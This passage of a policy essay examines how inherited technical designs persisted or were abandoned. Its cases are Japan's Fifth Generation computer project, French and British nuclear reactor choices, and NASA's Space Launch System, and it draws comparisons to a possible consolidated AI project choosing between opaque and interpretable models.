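By then ICOT also had programs for designing circuits, analysing genetic data, proving theorems and reasoning about law. These were all demonstrations that no company depended on. In June 1992 the institute asked foreign experts to evaluate the project. Many of them worked on logic programming, and some had collaborated with ICOT, so their criticism is stronger evidence than their praise.

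Shapiro thought the applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than others, partly because ICOT had built them in an artificial setting instead of with people who needed them. Alain Michard (1992) wrote in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that he had seen similar experiments on more traditional computers and could not tell what ICOT's special system added. Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that he was disappointed to see no direct effect on the Japanese computer makers, although they had supplied the staff and built much of the equipment.

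MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. But as Furukawa explained, the large programs would run only on ICOT's own machines, so the ministry paid for another two years of work to move them to ordinary computers running Unix. The two largest machines are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

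### Why industry did not take it up

The easiest explanation to document is that general-purpose computers improved too fast. Warren reported that advanced commercial processors already equalled the PSI machines, and thought commercial parallel computers might come close to the PIMs if somebody ported ICOT's software to them. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, expected specialised machines to prove crucial for logic eventually, but conceded that general-purpose ones had moved ahead by the time a specialised one was ready. Development time alone could make a specialised processor obsolete. Furukawa says the speed of ICOT's own processors quadrupled every three years. If commercial processors improved at that rate, they would become more than six times faster in four years, and would overtake a specialised processor that was designed to be five times faster but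 took those four years to build.

This was partly bad luck in what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, but ICOT also made the problem worse. MITI had fixed in advance the phases, the milestones and the hardware to be delivered, which Warren thought left too little room to change direction. Keith Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, asked whether the project had needed to build five machines. The project had escaped one inherited design but accumulated another, with its own chips, language and operating system. *The New York Times*, in a June 1992 story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, observed that Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability.

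Faster commercial processors explain the fate of the specialized machines better than the fate of logic programming. Once KL1 ran on Unix workstations, it could benefit from those processors too. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), in *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines*, compared the workstation version with the original machines and found that its performance across several computers depended entirely on the general-purpose software that passed messages between them. KL1 no longer needed special hardware, yet it never entered the mainstream.

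The language itself must therefore be part of the explanation. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher who had earlier predicted substantial success for the project, later concluded with a colleague that the manufacturers became disenchanted because they saw no stream of applications that customers found effective and because the project relied on a language outside the mainstream. Warren thought KL1 was too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the most efficient foundation for other languages. Carl Hewitt's *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) adds that compilers descended from conventional languages far outperformed ICOT's, and that ICOT had trouble with tasks such as letting many programs read a record while only one at a time may change it. Hewitt was promoting a rival approach to parallel computing, but his complaint about slow compilers fits Warren's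 doubts about KL1's efficiency as a foundation.

Defenders of the project reply that people judged it by goals it never had. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI wanted basic research that would benefit the world, not more competitive Japanese companies, and that by this standard the project succeeded. Foreign newspapers had expected machines that would think and talk, whereas Ueda, in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018), describes the technical goal as parallel inference for processing knowledge. But the original programme did include some of the larger ambitions, such as vision, speech and translation, which ICOT cut back in 1984 when the government halved the funding for the second phase. Fuchi said it would have been difficult to spend the ¥100 billion first proposed anyway. The misunderstanding explains the project's reputation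 for failure, but it does not explain why manufacturers who had worked inside it for a decade did not use its results.

The remaining explanation matters most for interpretable AI, though the project tested it least. A logic program contains only what somebody has written down. In the heating plant, a stopped pump won't starve the boiler if the tank is full and the stop lasts only a minute, or if the boiler is off for the summer. An engineer knows hundreds of such exceptions without having listed them, and each one needs another line in the program. Faster machines help only a little. If each further step of reasoning multiplies the possible chains by ten, a machine 2,500 times faster can search three steps further, and it still can't find a fact that nobody wrote down. Gallaire noticed that the project's applications relied more on parallel power than on new ideas, and wondered how far that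 could go.

Deep learning avoids this work but produces systems that are harder for people to read. A modern project could use an opaque model to write the missing rules, but people would have to check them, and there might be millions. ICOT's failure to win over industry does not settle whether this approach would work, because its demonstrations were never large enough for a shortage of written knowledge to be decisive.

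Both Michard's question about what the special system added and the manufacturers' decision depended on a comparison with conventional computers. MITI could choose a readable design and train people for it, but it could not stop other companies from improving the conventional design it had declined to inherit. A consolidated AI project would face a similar comparison even if it had absorbed all its rivals, because its users would remember what the last opaque models could do, and the project would still have copies of them.

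### The engineers who went back

Several evaluators thought the project's main product was its people. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Evan Tick (1992), who had worked at the institute, described engineers from competing companies cooperating with one another, with universities and with researchers abroad, which was unusual in Japanese companies in the early 1980s. Some of the engineers then changed employers, which surprised companies used to keeping their staff for life.

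The *Times* credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. With a hundred places and three-year terms, fewer than 400 people would have passed through ICOT in 11 years, so a total in the thousands would have to include people at the companies and universities that worked with it. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that lending researchers to a temporary institute was an effective way around the limited movement between Japanese employers, and that the project spread the knowledge it created. They still doubted it was a model for later projects. Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies which often joined government-sponsored consortia became more productive in research, partly because knowledge spread between members, but their figures combine many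 consortia and do not show the effect of this one.

Gallaire expected Japanese industry to draw heavily on ICOT's engineers when it began to build parallel computers. The skills he listed were managing fast local memories, sharing work among processors and designing the networks that connect them. These skills are useful for computers of any kind and don't require programs that people can read as logic.

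## State monopolies with an inherited reactor design: France and Britain

Japan's computer makers could ignore ICOT's machines because they had products and customers of their own. The state had more control over the electricity industries of post-war France and Britain. Each country had publicly owned electricity suppliers, a state agency that designed reactors, and engineers trained on one kind of reactor, which used graphite and carbon dioxide gas. France switched to American light-water reactors in 1969. Britain considered the American designs in 1965 but chose an improved version of its own design, and had no light-water power station until 1995.

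### Graphite, water and the bomb

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium. Each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms, but they travel too fast to do so efficiently unless a material called a moderator slows them down. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor that uses graphite as the moderator and carbon dioxide to carry the heat away can run on natural uranium. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both purposes. Water absorbs more neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched to about 3 per cent uranium-235, but the core can be much smaller.

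*Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*, a history by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines, traces both the graphite reactor and the light-water reactor to military origins. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. A country without an enrichment plant could therefore use a graphite reactor to make material for a bomb. The US Navy already had enriched uranium and wanted a compact engine for submarines, so it developed the light-water reactor.

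In France, the atomic energy commission (CEA) chose the reactor design. Charles de Gaulle's government had founded the CEA in 1945 and made it answerable to no particular ministry. *Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) describes how its steering committee settled on natural uranium in 1951. Nobody would sell France enriched uranium, and the committee wanted to stockpile plutonium, although no French government had yet decided to build a bomb. The committee chose graphite as the moderator, even though heavy water was also a good one and the CEA's staff had experience with it. The official reason was that French industry already made graphite. An engineer on the early designs suggested that some committee members also wanted to keep the heavy-water specialists away from the new reactors because many of them were Communists.

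### France: the utility against the designers

Électricité de France (EDF), the national electricity company, was responsible for supplying cheap, plentiful power. It entered the nuclear programme by offering to attach a small generator to the CEA's first plutonium reactor. The CEA agreed, provided the generator did not interfere with plutonium production. When the CEA designed a second reactor, EDF's engineers attended the monthly meetings, but the CEA did not expect them to comment on the design and cared little about the reactor's cost.

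EDF then built larger gas-graphite reactors of its own at Chinon and Saint-Laurent on the Loire. The French Senate reviewed their record in 1970. The 480-megawatt Chinon 3 was out of action for 76 per cent of its first two years, and EDF had to replace all 37,000 of its fuel elements. A gas-graphite reactor needed a lot of fuel, spread over some 3,000 channels, as well as an elaborate system to detect leaks and a large machine to load the fuel. Small faults could therefore cause long stoppages.

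The American company Westinghouse was offering light-water reactors that cost less to build. EDF and the CEA spent two years jointly studying American designs. According to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, EDF concluded that a light-water station would be about 20 per cent cheaper even after paying for enrichment, and that the independence France gained from natural uranium was not worth the extra cost. The CEA disputed the figures.

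The senators' own estimates, which they based on the opinions of most of their witnesses, were a little more cautious:

| | Light water compared with gas-graphite |
|---|---|
| Construction | 10 to 20 per cent cheaper |
| Operation | Gas-graphite about 10 per cent dearer |
| Fuel | About the same, but the first load costs more |
| Source of fuel | Enriched in the United States, instead of French natural uranium |

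They warned that such comparisons were fragile. Raising the interest rate in the calculation from 7 to 10 per cent would add more than 20 per cent to the price of electricity from either design. The CEA's design also had trouble competing with oil. Its planners had aimed to match power stations burning oil at 8 centimes per unit of heat, but the price of oil had fallen to 6.

The senators thought that gas-graphite had stopped being economic in about 1964 and that France should have abandoned it by 1965 or 1966. They said the delay came about because the CEA hoped a new, ring-shaped fuel element would rescue the design, ministers cared about energy independence, and giving up what people called the "French" type of reactor could look like a national failure. (Britain had adopted it first.) De Gaulle, for whom independence from the United States was a central aim, resigned in April 1969. On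 13 November his successor's government announced that EDF would build several large stations using enriched uranium. The government called this "diversification" and promised that the CEA would continue to study natural uranium.

Four weeks earlier, a fuel-loading mistake at Saint-Laurent had melted 50 kilograms of uranium. The press linked the accident to the change of policy, but Hecht told the Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2015) that EDF had already decided to drop the design.

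EDF kept its gas-graphite reactors running and finished two more, at Saint-Laurent and Bugey. The Bugey reactor ran until 1994. In 1969 EDF workers, fearing for their jobs, went on strike to defend the old design. The senators sympathised with engineers who had given 15 years to it and suddenly felt disowned, and thought the government should have explained its reasons to them. The senators wanted the CEA to concentrate on fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use and which most experts expected to replace light water eventually.

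France also had some experience with light-water reactors by then. EDF and Belgian partners had built a 242-megawatt light-water station at Chooz in the Ardennes and ordered a larger one at Tihange. The CEA had a prototype light-water submarine reactor at Cadarache, according to *The technological priorities of French nuclear power* in Reflets de la physique. Chooz was not encouraging, since damage inside the reactor had closed it from February 1968 to May 1970. But EDF's engineers had seen the faults of both designs firsthand.

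### Britain: the bids for Dungeness B

Britain's first civil reactors, called Magnox after the alloy around their fuel, also burned natural uranium. The state's Atomic Energy Authority (AEA) designed them and pressed the government to order a series. *Going Critical*, a hostile but detailed history by Walter Patterson (1985), recounts that the electricity industry had just one month to comment on the plan.

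The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) took over power generation in England and Wales in 1958, and its chairman, Christopher Hinton, could stand up to the AEA. He had directed the construction of Britain's plutonium factories and sat on the AEA's board. In 1961 he argued that a country could sensibly buy a licence for reactor technology that others had invented, and the CEGB began to take an interest in a Canadian heavy-water design. When a member of parliament suggested that the AEA must now be following its main client's wishes, Hinton replied that the AEA was "guided by what they think our requirements ought to be".

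The AEA wanted the next stations to use its advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). The AGR kept the old design's graphite and carbon dioxide but burned enriched uranium oxide, which can withstand higher temperatures. According to the French senators' figures, it turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity instead of 30, and needed 400 fuel channels instead of 3,000. It seemed to fix the old design's main faults while using the same expertise. A pilot plant of about 30 megawatts had worked well since 1963.

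In 1964 the government told the CEGB to invite bids for a station at Dungeness, on the Kent coast, using either the AGR or an American light-water reactor. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom* says the CEGB pushed for the American technology. But Hinton retired that December, two months before the bids were due, and the CEGB assessed them "in conjunction with" the AEA, whose own design was competing. In May 1965 the Minister of Power, Fred Lee, announced their joint recommendation of the AGR and told the House of Commons that "we have hit the jackpot" (Hansard, 1965).

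The CEGB's published appraisal put the cost of electricity from the winning AGR at 0.457 old pence per kilowatt-hour, and from the best light-water bid at 0.489, or 7 per cent more. Nearly all of the gap came from one assumption. A light-water reactor has to shut down for refuelling, whereas the designers expected to refuel the AGR while it was running, so the appraisal added about 6.5 per cent to the light-water figure. Without that addition, light water would have cost

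0.489 / 1.065 = 0.459,

which is practically the same as the AGR. Patterson reports that by 1985 no commercial AGR had ever refuelled its whole core at full power.

Accounting choices could also change the result by more than the gap between the bids. A press report, NZPA's *Atom Power Wins Against Coal*, gives a cost of only 0.41 pence if the station ran at 75 per cent of capacity and the CEGB spread the station's cost over 30 years instead of 20. Lee told the Commons that the AGR looked better the longer the assumed life. The CEGB reviewed the bids again that summer and still preferred the AGR, according to a written answer in Hansard (1965). By then the CEGB, as the customer, shared the designers' view, or at least no longer resisted it.

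### From Dungeness B to Sizewell B

Each reactor at Dungeness B was to be about 20 times as powerful as the pilot plant. The winning company, Atomic Power Constructions, had only a preliminary design when work began. The steel lining of the concrete pressure vessel warped, so the boilers did not fit, and workers had to take down and rebuild its upper half. The hot carbon dioxide then proved so dense that it shook the fittings. By 1970, when the station was supposed to open, the company had collapsed. Dungeness B started up in December 1982, at more than five times the estimated cost and with its planned output cut by over 20 per cent.

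Britain could have limited the damage by waiting to see how Dungeness B performed, but the electricity boards ordered four more AGR stations by 1970, before any full-size AGR had run. They committed without a trial year like the one in the earlier planner example.

In 1973 the CEGB asked to build American light-water reactors. It proposed about 18 new nuclear stations, though its chairman had said 16 months earlier that it would need at most four. Ministers refused and in 1974 chose another British design, a heavy-water reactor. They dropped it in 1978 and approved two more AGR stations. The decision to build a light-water reactor, Sizewell B in Suffolk, came in 1980. A three-year public inquiry and eight years of construction followed, and the station opened in 1995.

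The economist David Henderson estimated in 1977 that choosing the AGR had cost Britain up to £2.1 billion, and called it one of the three worst civil investment decisions in history. John Kay, in *Britain’s ‘great leap forward’ was start of nuclear power failure*, agrees that it was among the worst commercial decisions ever made. But Henderson's figure depends on what light-water reactors would have cost. Jones points out in the first part of Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme* that on Henderson's assumptions Sizewell B, a light-water reactor, should have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. Sizewell B was the only one of its kind in Britain, and a series might have been cheaper, but the gap still suggests that Henderson overstated the loss. Jones adds that Torness, one of the last AGR stations, took eight years to build, the same as Sizewell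 B, so by the end the British had apparently learned to build their own design about as well as the foreign one.

### Why France switched first

| | Britain, 1965 | France, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about its own design | A successful pilot plant | Full-size reactors with long stoppages |
| Comparison with light water | Bids on paper; AGR 7 per cent cheaper | Two-year study; EDF found light water about 20 per cent cheaper |
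| Advice to ministers | Utility and designers agreed | Utility and designers disagreed |
| Improved version of the old design | The AGR | None ready |

Britain, like France, had a strong customer. The CEGB was a large organisation with its own engineers, and under Hinton it had been at least as critical of the designers as EDF was. It lost its influence when Hinton left and the AEA helped to assess the bids. The AEA was also powerful. It had more than 41,000 employees in the early 1960s and spent about a third of the state's civil research budget, according to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023). Using government archives, Kelsey supports Henderson's claim that state engineers dominated the advice ministers received, while sceptics in separate departments could not combine their objections.

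EDF had its own figures and was willing to defend them against the CEA. The senators deplored this rivalry as a waste of taxpayers' money, but without it no French agency would have had both the knowledge and a reason to question the design. A merged AI project that built the models and also decided how the government used them would lack such a critic. Even an independent user, though, would press only for what it wanted, as EDF did for cheap electricity. A ministry that wanted cheap and capable AI would push a project towards interpretable designs only if it also had to answer for decisions that nobody could explain.

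Independence was also of limited use to the CEGB because it lacked the final say over which reactors to build. By 1973 it wanted light-water reactors about as much as EDF had, but the government overruled it.

The foreign evidence for light water became much stronger between the two decisions. When Britain compared the bids, the main sign that light water was economic was a New Jersey utility's unsubsidised order for the Oyster Creek station in December 1963. Patterson says that manufacturers were selling such early stations at a loss, and that their losses had reached about $2 billion by 1976. Doubts about the American prices in 1965 were therefore justified. By the middle of 1970, American companies had sold 126 light-water reactors, which is hard to explain by loss-making offers alone. French officials may still have been too optimistic. Global Chance, a group critical of French nuclear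 policy, observes that an official report of 1973 assumed a lower construction cost for a light-water reactor than any other report in its series.

France hardly did better than Britain in 1965, when, according to the senators, it should already have been changing course, and it went on building gas-graphite reactors for another four years. One advantage it had in 1969 was that its old design had no promising successor. Any version with enriched fuel would have needed American uranium, because France's own enrichment plant served the weapons programme and could not supply power stations at a reasonable cost. A gas-cooled reactor that needed imported fuel no longer offered independence. Britain did have a promising successor to its inherited design, and spent the next 15 years trying to make it work. AI developers are in a position more like Britain's, because there is nearly always a better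 transformer to build next.

Political change probably helped France switch to light water. De Gaulle's departure removed an obstacle, and EDF had a worked-out alternative ready for the new government. Britain changed governments in 1964, 1970, 1974 and 1979, but none of these changes led to a quick decision for light water. According to *The Retreat from 'High Technology' in Post-War Britain* (Kelsey, 2023), the Treasury's growing scepticism about state-led research during the 1970s, before Margaret Thatcher took office, eventually weakened the AGR.

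National pride existed in both countries, so it does not explain the difference between them. It slowed the French decision, and Jones thinks British engineers were proud of a field they had led and also sincerely believed that gas cooling was technically better and safer. But pride can also attach to an imported design. According to the publisher's description of Hecht's *The Radiance of France*, the French "made" the American system French after adopting it.

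### How light water came to dominate

Both countries were choosing reactors when light water was already beginning to take over the market. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990), the best-known explanation of its success, applies the theory of increasing returns to the industry's history. In Cowan's account, light water dominates, although many people consider it inferior to other designs, because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. When President Eisenhower promised civilian nuclear power in 1953, the quickest way to provide it was to adapt a naval reactor. The resulting plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was far from economic, but it gave Westinghouse a head start. Each later order brought more experience, and by the time other designs were ready for the market, light water was hard to displace.

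The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a less surprising explanation. Light water proved the most economical and reliable of the several reactor types that American officials built for experiments and demonstrations, which also included heavy-water, sodium-graphite and fast breeder designs. The government concentrated on light water only after the others had failed in a second round of demonstrations. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* similarly says that such programmes weeded out designs that were too difficult, less safe or uneconomic, though it counts some gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors among the successes.

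These trials are good evidence that light water was the best choice available to an American utility in the 1960s. They are weaker evidence that it was the best design, because the Navy had already paid to solve many of its problems and the United States already had enrichment plants. Another design might have done better with the same funding, but there is no way to test that now.

The early history of gas cooling is harder to reconcile with Cowan's argument. Britain's Calder Hall began supplying the public grid in 1956, before Shippingport opened, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which largely accepts Cowan's argument, says that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. So being first to generate electricity did not secure the market. The size of the American programme appears to have mattered more. British and French reactors also had government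 support, captive customers and years of development, but the two countries divided their efforts, and each British consortium built its own variation. Every new station was partly a prototype, so builders could learn less from the one before.

### A switch to somebody else's inheritance

In 1970 EDF had about 2,300 megawatts of gas-graphite capacity running or under construction. American companies had sold almost 88,000 megawatts of light-water reactors, 38 times as much. By switching to light-water reactors, France lost the benefit of its own experience but gained access to the much greater experience of American companies, through licences that French manufacturers had obtained from Westinghouse and General Electric.

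The senators wanted France to take that stock as it was. They complained that engineers always want to improve on others' work, and advised against any change to the American plans for the first stations. The licensors would guarantee the results only if the French followed their specifications exactly. The senators also doubted the case for building a heavy-water station on the Canadian model, although Canada had a working programme. They thought private industry should take the lead on high-temperature gas reactors.

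The French case is therefore good evidence that a state monopoly can abandon a design after spending heavily on it and training staff for it, but poor evidence that one would switch to a less established design. For a consolidated AI project, the equivalent of the light-water reactor would be a foreign system that already worked better than its own, and today that would almost certainly be another opaque model.

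France did pay for one unproven design. By 1970 the CEA had spent nearly 1.5 billion francs on fast breeders and was building a 250-megawatt demonstration plant, Phénix. French experts hoped that breeders would be economic in about 15 years, while Americans said 25 or 30. But EDF did not have to wait for breeders, because it could fill its orders with light-water reactors.

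## A rocket required by law to reuse Shuttle hardware and staff: the Space Launch System

The French government gave up its gas-graphite reactors by announcing a new policy. NASA had less freedom to give up Space Shuttle technology, because the U.S. Congress wrote its reuse into law in 2010. With the Shuttle about to retire, the NASA Authorization Act required the agency to replace it with a very large rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and to use the Shuttle's parts, contracts and workers where it could. The SLS first flew in November 2022, almost six years after Congress's target date.

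### What the Act required

The Act required NASA to use, "to the extent practicable", the contracts, investments, workforce and industrial base of the Shuttle and of Constellation, a Moon programme that the government cancelled in 2010. It names liquid-fuel engines, the Shuttle's external tank and solid rocket motors. It also directed NASA to retain critical skills in engines, large fuel tanks and ground testing, and to extend or modify existing contracts, partly to avoid paying companies for ending them early.

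The words "to the extent practicable" gave NASA some discretion. It could have argued that a new engine was more practical than an old one, and the Act also called for a rocket that could take in new technology and for companies to be able to compete to supply some of its parts. But the Act required, without that qualification, that the finished rocket lift at least 130 tons into low orbit, and it set a goal of having the core operational by the end of 2016. NASA had 90 days to send Congress a report on the design, including its plan for using the existing contracts and workforce.

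NASA had little reason to use the freedom it had to choose other designs. Studies at the time found that reusing Shuttle hardware would save a lot of money and time, according to *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General. Politics and the engineering forecasts both favored reuse, so the law alone does not explain the design.

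| Part | What NASA inherited | What it had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Main engines | 16 Shuttle engines, enough for four flights | New electronic controller, more heat protection |
| Boosters | Steel cases for eight flights | Five segments instead of four, insulation without asbestos |
| Core stage | The external tank's diameter and its factory in New Orleans | New structure, with the engines underneath |
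| Launch site | Assembly building, transporter and pad in Florida | Adapted for a taller rocket |
| Suppliers | Constellation contracts for engines and boosters, from 2006 | Extended without competition |

### What the savings turned into

NASA originally expected its four engine and booster contracts to cost $7 billion over 14 years. By 2023 the auditors expected at least $13.1 billion over nearly 25 years. This comparison is a little unfair to the SLS, because about $4 billion of the total went to Constellation and some of the growth paid for extra engines and boosters. NASA's managers said they did not accept the audit's presentation of the facts, though the auditors complained that the managers never specified which facts. But it is hard to dispute that Aerojet Rocketdyne had finished adapting only five of the 16 old engines when its contract for that work ended in 2020.

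The figures most often quoted for the rocket measure different things:

| Figure | Amount | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch | $4.1 billion | Rocket ($2.2 billion), Orion crew capsule ($1 billion), European service module ($0.3 billion), ground systems ($0.57 billion) | Past development and later upgrades |
| One Shuttle-era engine | $104.5 million | Manufacturing | Overhead |
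| One new engine, from the seventh on | $70.5 million | Manufacturing | $2.3 billion for restarting production, the first six engines, overhead and fees |

The launch estimate comes from a 2021 report by NASA's Office of Inspector General, and the 2023 audit raised it to at least $4.2 billion. *Space Launch System* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the cost of developing the rocket's first version at $11.8 billion. That money is a sunk cost, but it still counts when judging whether the law saved money.

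The contract for 24 new engines is worth $3.6 billion, or $150 million each. Manufacturing a new engine costs $70.5 million, about 30 per cent less than the $104.5 million for a Shuttle engine. The Shuttle's engines were expensive because engineers had designed them for reuse, but the SLS drops its engines into the ocean after one flight. The four on the first SLS flight had already made 25 Shuttle flights between them, and the SLS flight brought the total to 29. Manufacturing them therefore cost about $14 million per flight, excluding refurbishment between flights, compared with $70.5 million for a new engine.

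### Why old parts were expensive

The old parts needed a lot of work to fit the new rocket. The engines' electronic controllers were obsolete, and manufacturers no longer made many of the components. Aerojet hoped to reuse a controller design from Constellation but found that it needed a new one. NASA already owned the 16 engines, but adapting them cost about $37 million each. The boosters' old insulation contained asbestos, and replacing it took hundreds of tests and caused $365 million in cost overruns.

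Low production made everything dearer. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, while the first two SLS flights were more than three years apart. The estimate of $4.1 billion assumes about one launch a year. Suppose that $2 billion of this is the yearly cost of keeping factories, staff and launch pads ready, and that the other $2.1 billion is the extra cost of each launch. With one launch every three years, each would cost

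3 × 2 + 2.1 = $8.1 billion,

whereas with two launches a year, each would cost $3.1 billion.

The contracts gave suppliers little reason to economise. Most of the work was on cost-plus terms, under which NASA pays whatever the work costs plus a fee. NASA officials defended these terms for the new engines, saying a fixed price would have been risky because nobody had yet built one. But NASA did not use the fees to penalise failure. It rated Aerojet's work on the old engines at 89 out of 100, "very good", and paid the company almost $29 million in fees.

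Extending the old contracts instead of holding a competition in 2011 also made it reasonable not to hold one later. NASA OIG reports that when more core and upper stages were needed, NASA estimated that a new contractor would have to spend $4.5 billion on factories and manufacturing processes. If the new contractor had saved $300 million on every launch, NASA would have needed 15 launches to recover that amount.

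By 2023 senior NASA officials were telling GAO that the rocket was unaffordable at current costs. NASA considered buying launches as a service from one company, but Scott told Congress for the Inspector General's office that the plan relied on unrealistic assumptions and would probably miss its savings target. GAO had been asking NASA since 2014 to set a baseline for production costs. In August 2026 GAO was still asking for clearer figures on Artemis, the Moon programme that uses the SLS, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026).

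### The case for the law

The Act's supporters wanted to keep abilities that would be hard for the country to rebuild. This aim appears in the title of a 2010 Senate press release published by SpaceRef, *Committee Approves Hutchison Cosponsored Bill to Preserve America's Human Spaceflight Capabilities*. The concern extended beyond space travel, since the Act required NASA to consult the Secretary of Defense about how the Shuttle's end would affect rocket motor makers.

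The rocket has also worked. It sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon in 2022 and took astronauts there and back on Artemis II in April 2026. NASA officials maintained that adapting the Shuttle's engine was a smaller job than developing a new one. They may be right, since new rockets also run late and over budget, and nobody built the alternative for comparison.

But the law preserved the contracts better than the expertise, which an agency keeps by using it. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told reporters in February 2026 that "your skills atrophy, you lose muscle memory" when launches are three years apart, and wondered whether the staff would wait for the next one. The Spokesman-Review article that quotes him, *NASA revamps Artemis plan, adding one more mission near Earth*, also reports that nearly a fifth of NASA's own workforce had left in the previous round of government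 cuts.

### In 2026 NASA cancelled the newer parts

Isaacman was announcing an overhaul of Artemis. CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays* reports that a safety panel had just criticised the plan for attempting too many new things on one mission. NASA would now fly the rocket more often in roughly its existing form and cancel a more powerful version. Artemis III, originally planned as the first landing, will instead practise docking with lunar landers near the Earth. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) says that in October the mission was on schedule for the middle of 2027. The first landing is due in 2028.

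The cancelled hardware was nearly all new. It included a larger upper stage, an adapter to connect it to Orion, a second mobile launch tower and a module for a lunar space station. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the Inspector General criticised the cost of these contracts in a memo. They had started at under $2.8 billion, according to Spider's Web's *Powrót na Księżyc miał być wielki. Został rachunek na 5,9 mld dol* (2026). The cost of the upper stage alone had risen from $962 million to nearly $2 billion, and no stage was ready to fly.

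NASA abandoned the tower despite having spent so much on it, and wrote off $1.6 billion of work on it in its 2026 accounts (Jspace News' *NASA's fiscal 2026 net cost rose 4% to $24.7 billion* (2026)). Workers had put up much of the structure, but it was still years from being usable. A state agency can evidently write off a large recent investment. NASA kept the engines, boosters and tank, which were flying.

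NASA has also moved away from the 130-ton requirement. GAO lists the first version's lifting capacity as 70 tons, and NASA now plans to keep flying something close to that version. The Act required 130 tons outright but Shuttle parts only where practicable, yet the weaker instruction has lasted longer. This suggests that the law's wording mattered less than the working factories and contracts that grew up under it.

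The main suppliers also had to agree to the overhaul, including Boeing, which was building the cancelled upper stage. NASASpaceFlight's *NASA's Artemis 'Course Correction' Boosts Moonward Momentum* (2026) reports that they largely endorsed it. The promise of a launch about every ten months presumably helped, because Boeing also builds the core stages and would need to make more of them.

### What commercial rockets changed

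Commercial rockets have taken some of the SLS's work. In 2021 NASA hired SpaceX to launch Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, instead of using the SLS. NASA is also considering replacing the SLS's cancelled upper stage with a longer version of Centaur V, which a private company already makes for its own Vulcan rocket. A Vulcan failed to reach orbit on 15 November 2026, which may complicate this. Congress settled the main features of the SLS before there was anything to test. For lunar landers, by contrast, NASA is paying two companies to develop them, and CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that it will not choose between them until tests show which is better.

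Rivals have not yet replaced the rocket. In March 2026 NASA asked companies for ideas on transport to the Moon, but Isaacman said none offered a complete replacement by 2028 or 2029, according to *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. NASA still plans to move gradually to commercial transport. The timing matters because the United States is competing with China. In *'I think we will prevail'*, an interview with Gohd (2026), Isaacman discussed the consequences of losing the new race to the Moon.

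Starship's success may even have helped the SLS. In November 2026 SpaceX's Starship reached orbit and its upper stage returned to the launch tower, a first for a fully reusable upper stage. Dreier (2026), in *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure*, observes that people once expected Starship to make cancelling the SLS inevitable, yet NASA's administrator now supports the SLS. Dreier also describes growing anxiety in federal agencies about depending on SpaceX, which may prefer to use Starship for its own satellites and data centres. Because Starship might not be available, a rocket that the government controls looks more attractive, even though it costs more.

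### Jobs, suppliers and legislators in an AI project

The SLS had political support because its benefits were concentrated in a few states, while its cost was spread across all taxpayers. If a cheaper rocket saved $1.5 billion a year but ended 10,000 jobs in those states, each of 150 million taxpayers would save $10 a year and hardly notice, while the workers and their senators would notice the loss at once.

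A consolidated AI project could gain similar supporters. It would probably need a law to set it up, and legislators whose regions had data centres or chip factories could ask for terms in return for their votes. A clause requiring the project to use existing models, facilities and contracts "to the extent practicable" would sound sensible, as the Space Launch System's clause did in 2010. Companies that already supply public programmes such as the Genesis Mission would be well placed to have their contracts extended without competition. After a few years, switching suppliers might cost enough to justify keeping the existing ones.

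However, data-centre jobs depend much less on a particular design than rocket jobs do. A booster factory has little work if NASA stops using boosters, but a data centre needs electricians, cooling and security whatever kind of model it runs. Its senator would want it to stay busy, and weight-sparse transformers would keep it busy because they need so much computing. A legible design that needed far less computing might meet more opposition. Data centres also employ fairly few people once they are built, and the few thousand researchers who develop the leading models would be a small voting bloc who could probably find good jobs elsewhere.

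The chip manufacturer has a more direct interest in the current design, but it could also make a different chip. It might accept the change if the project offered a large enough order, much as Boeing accepted the loss of its upper stage.

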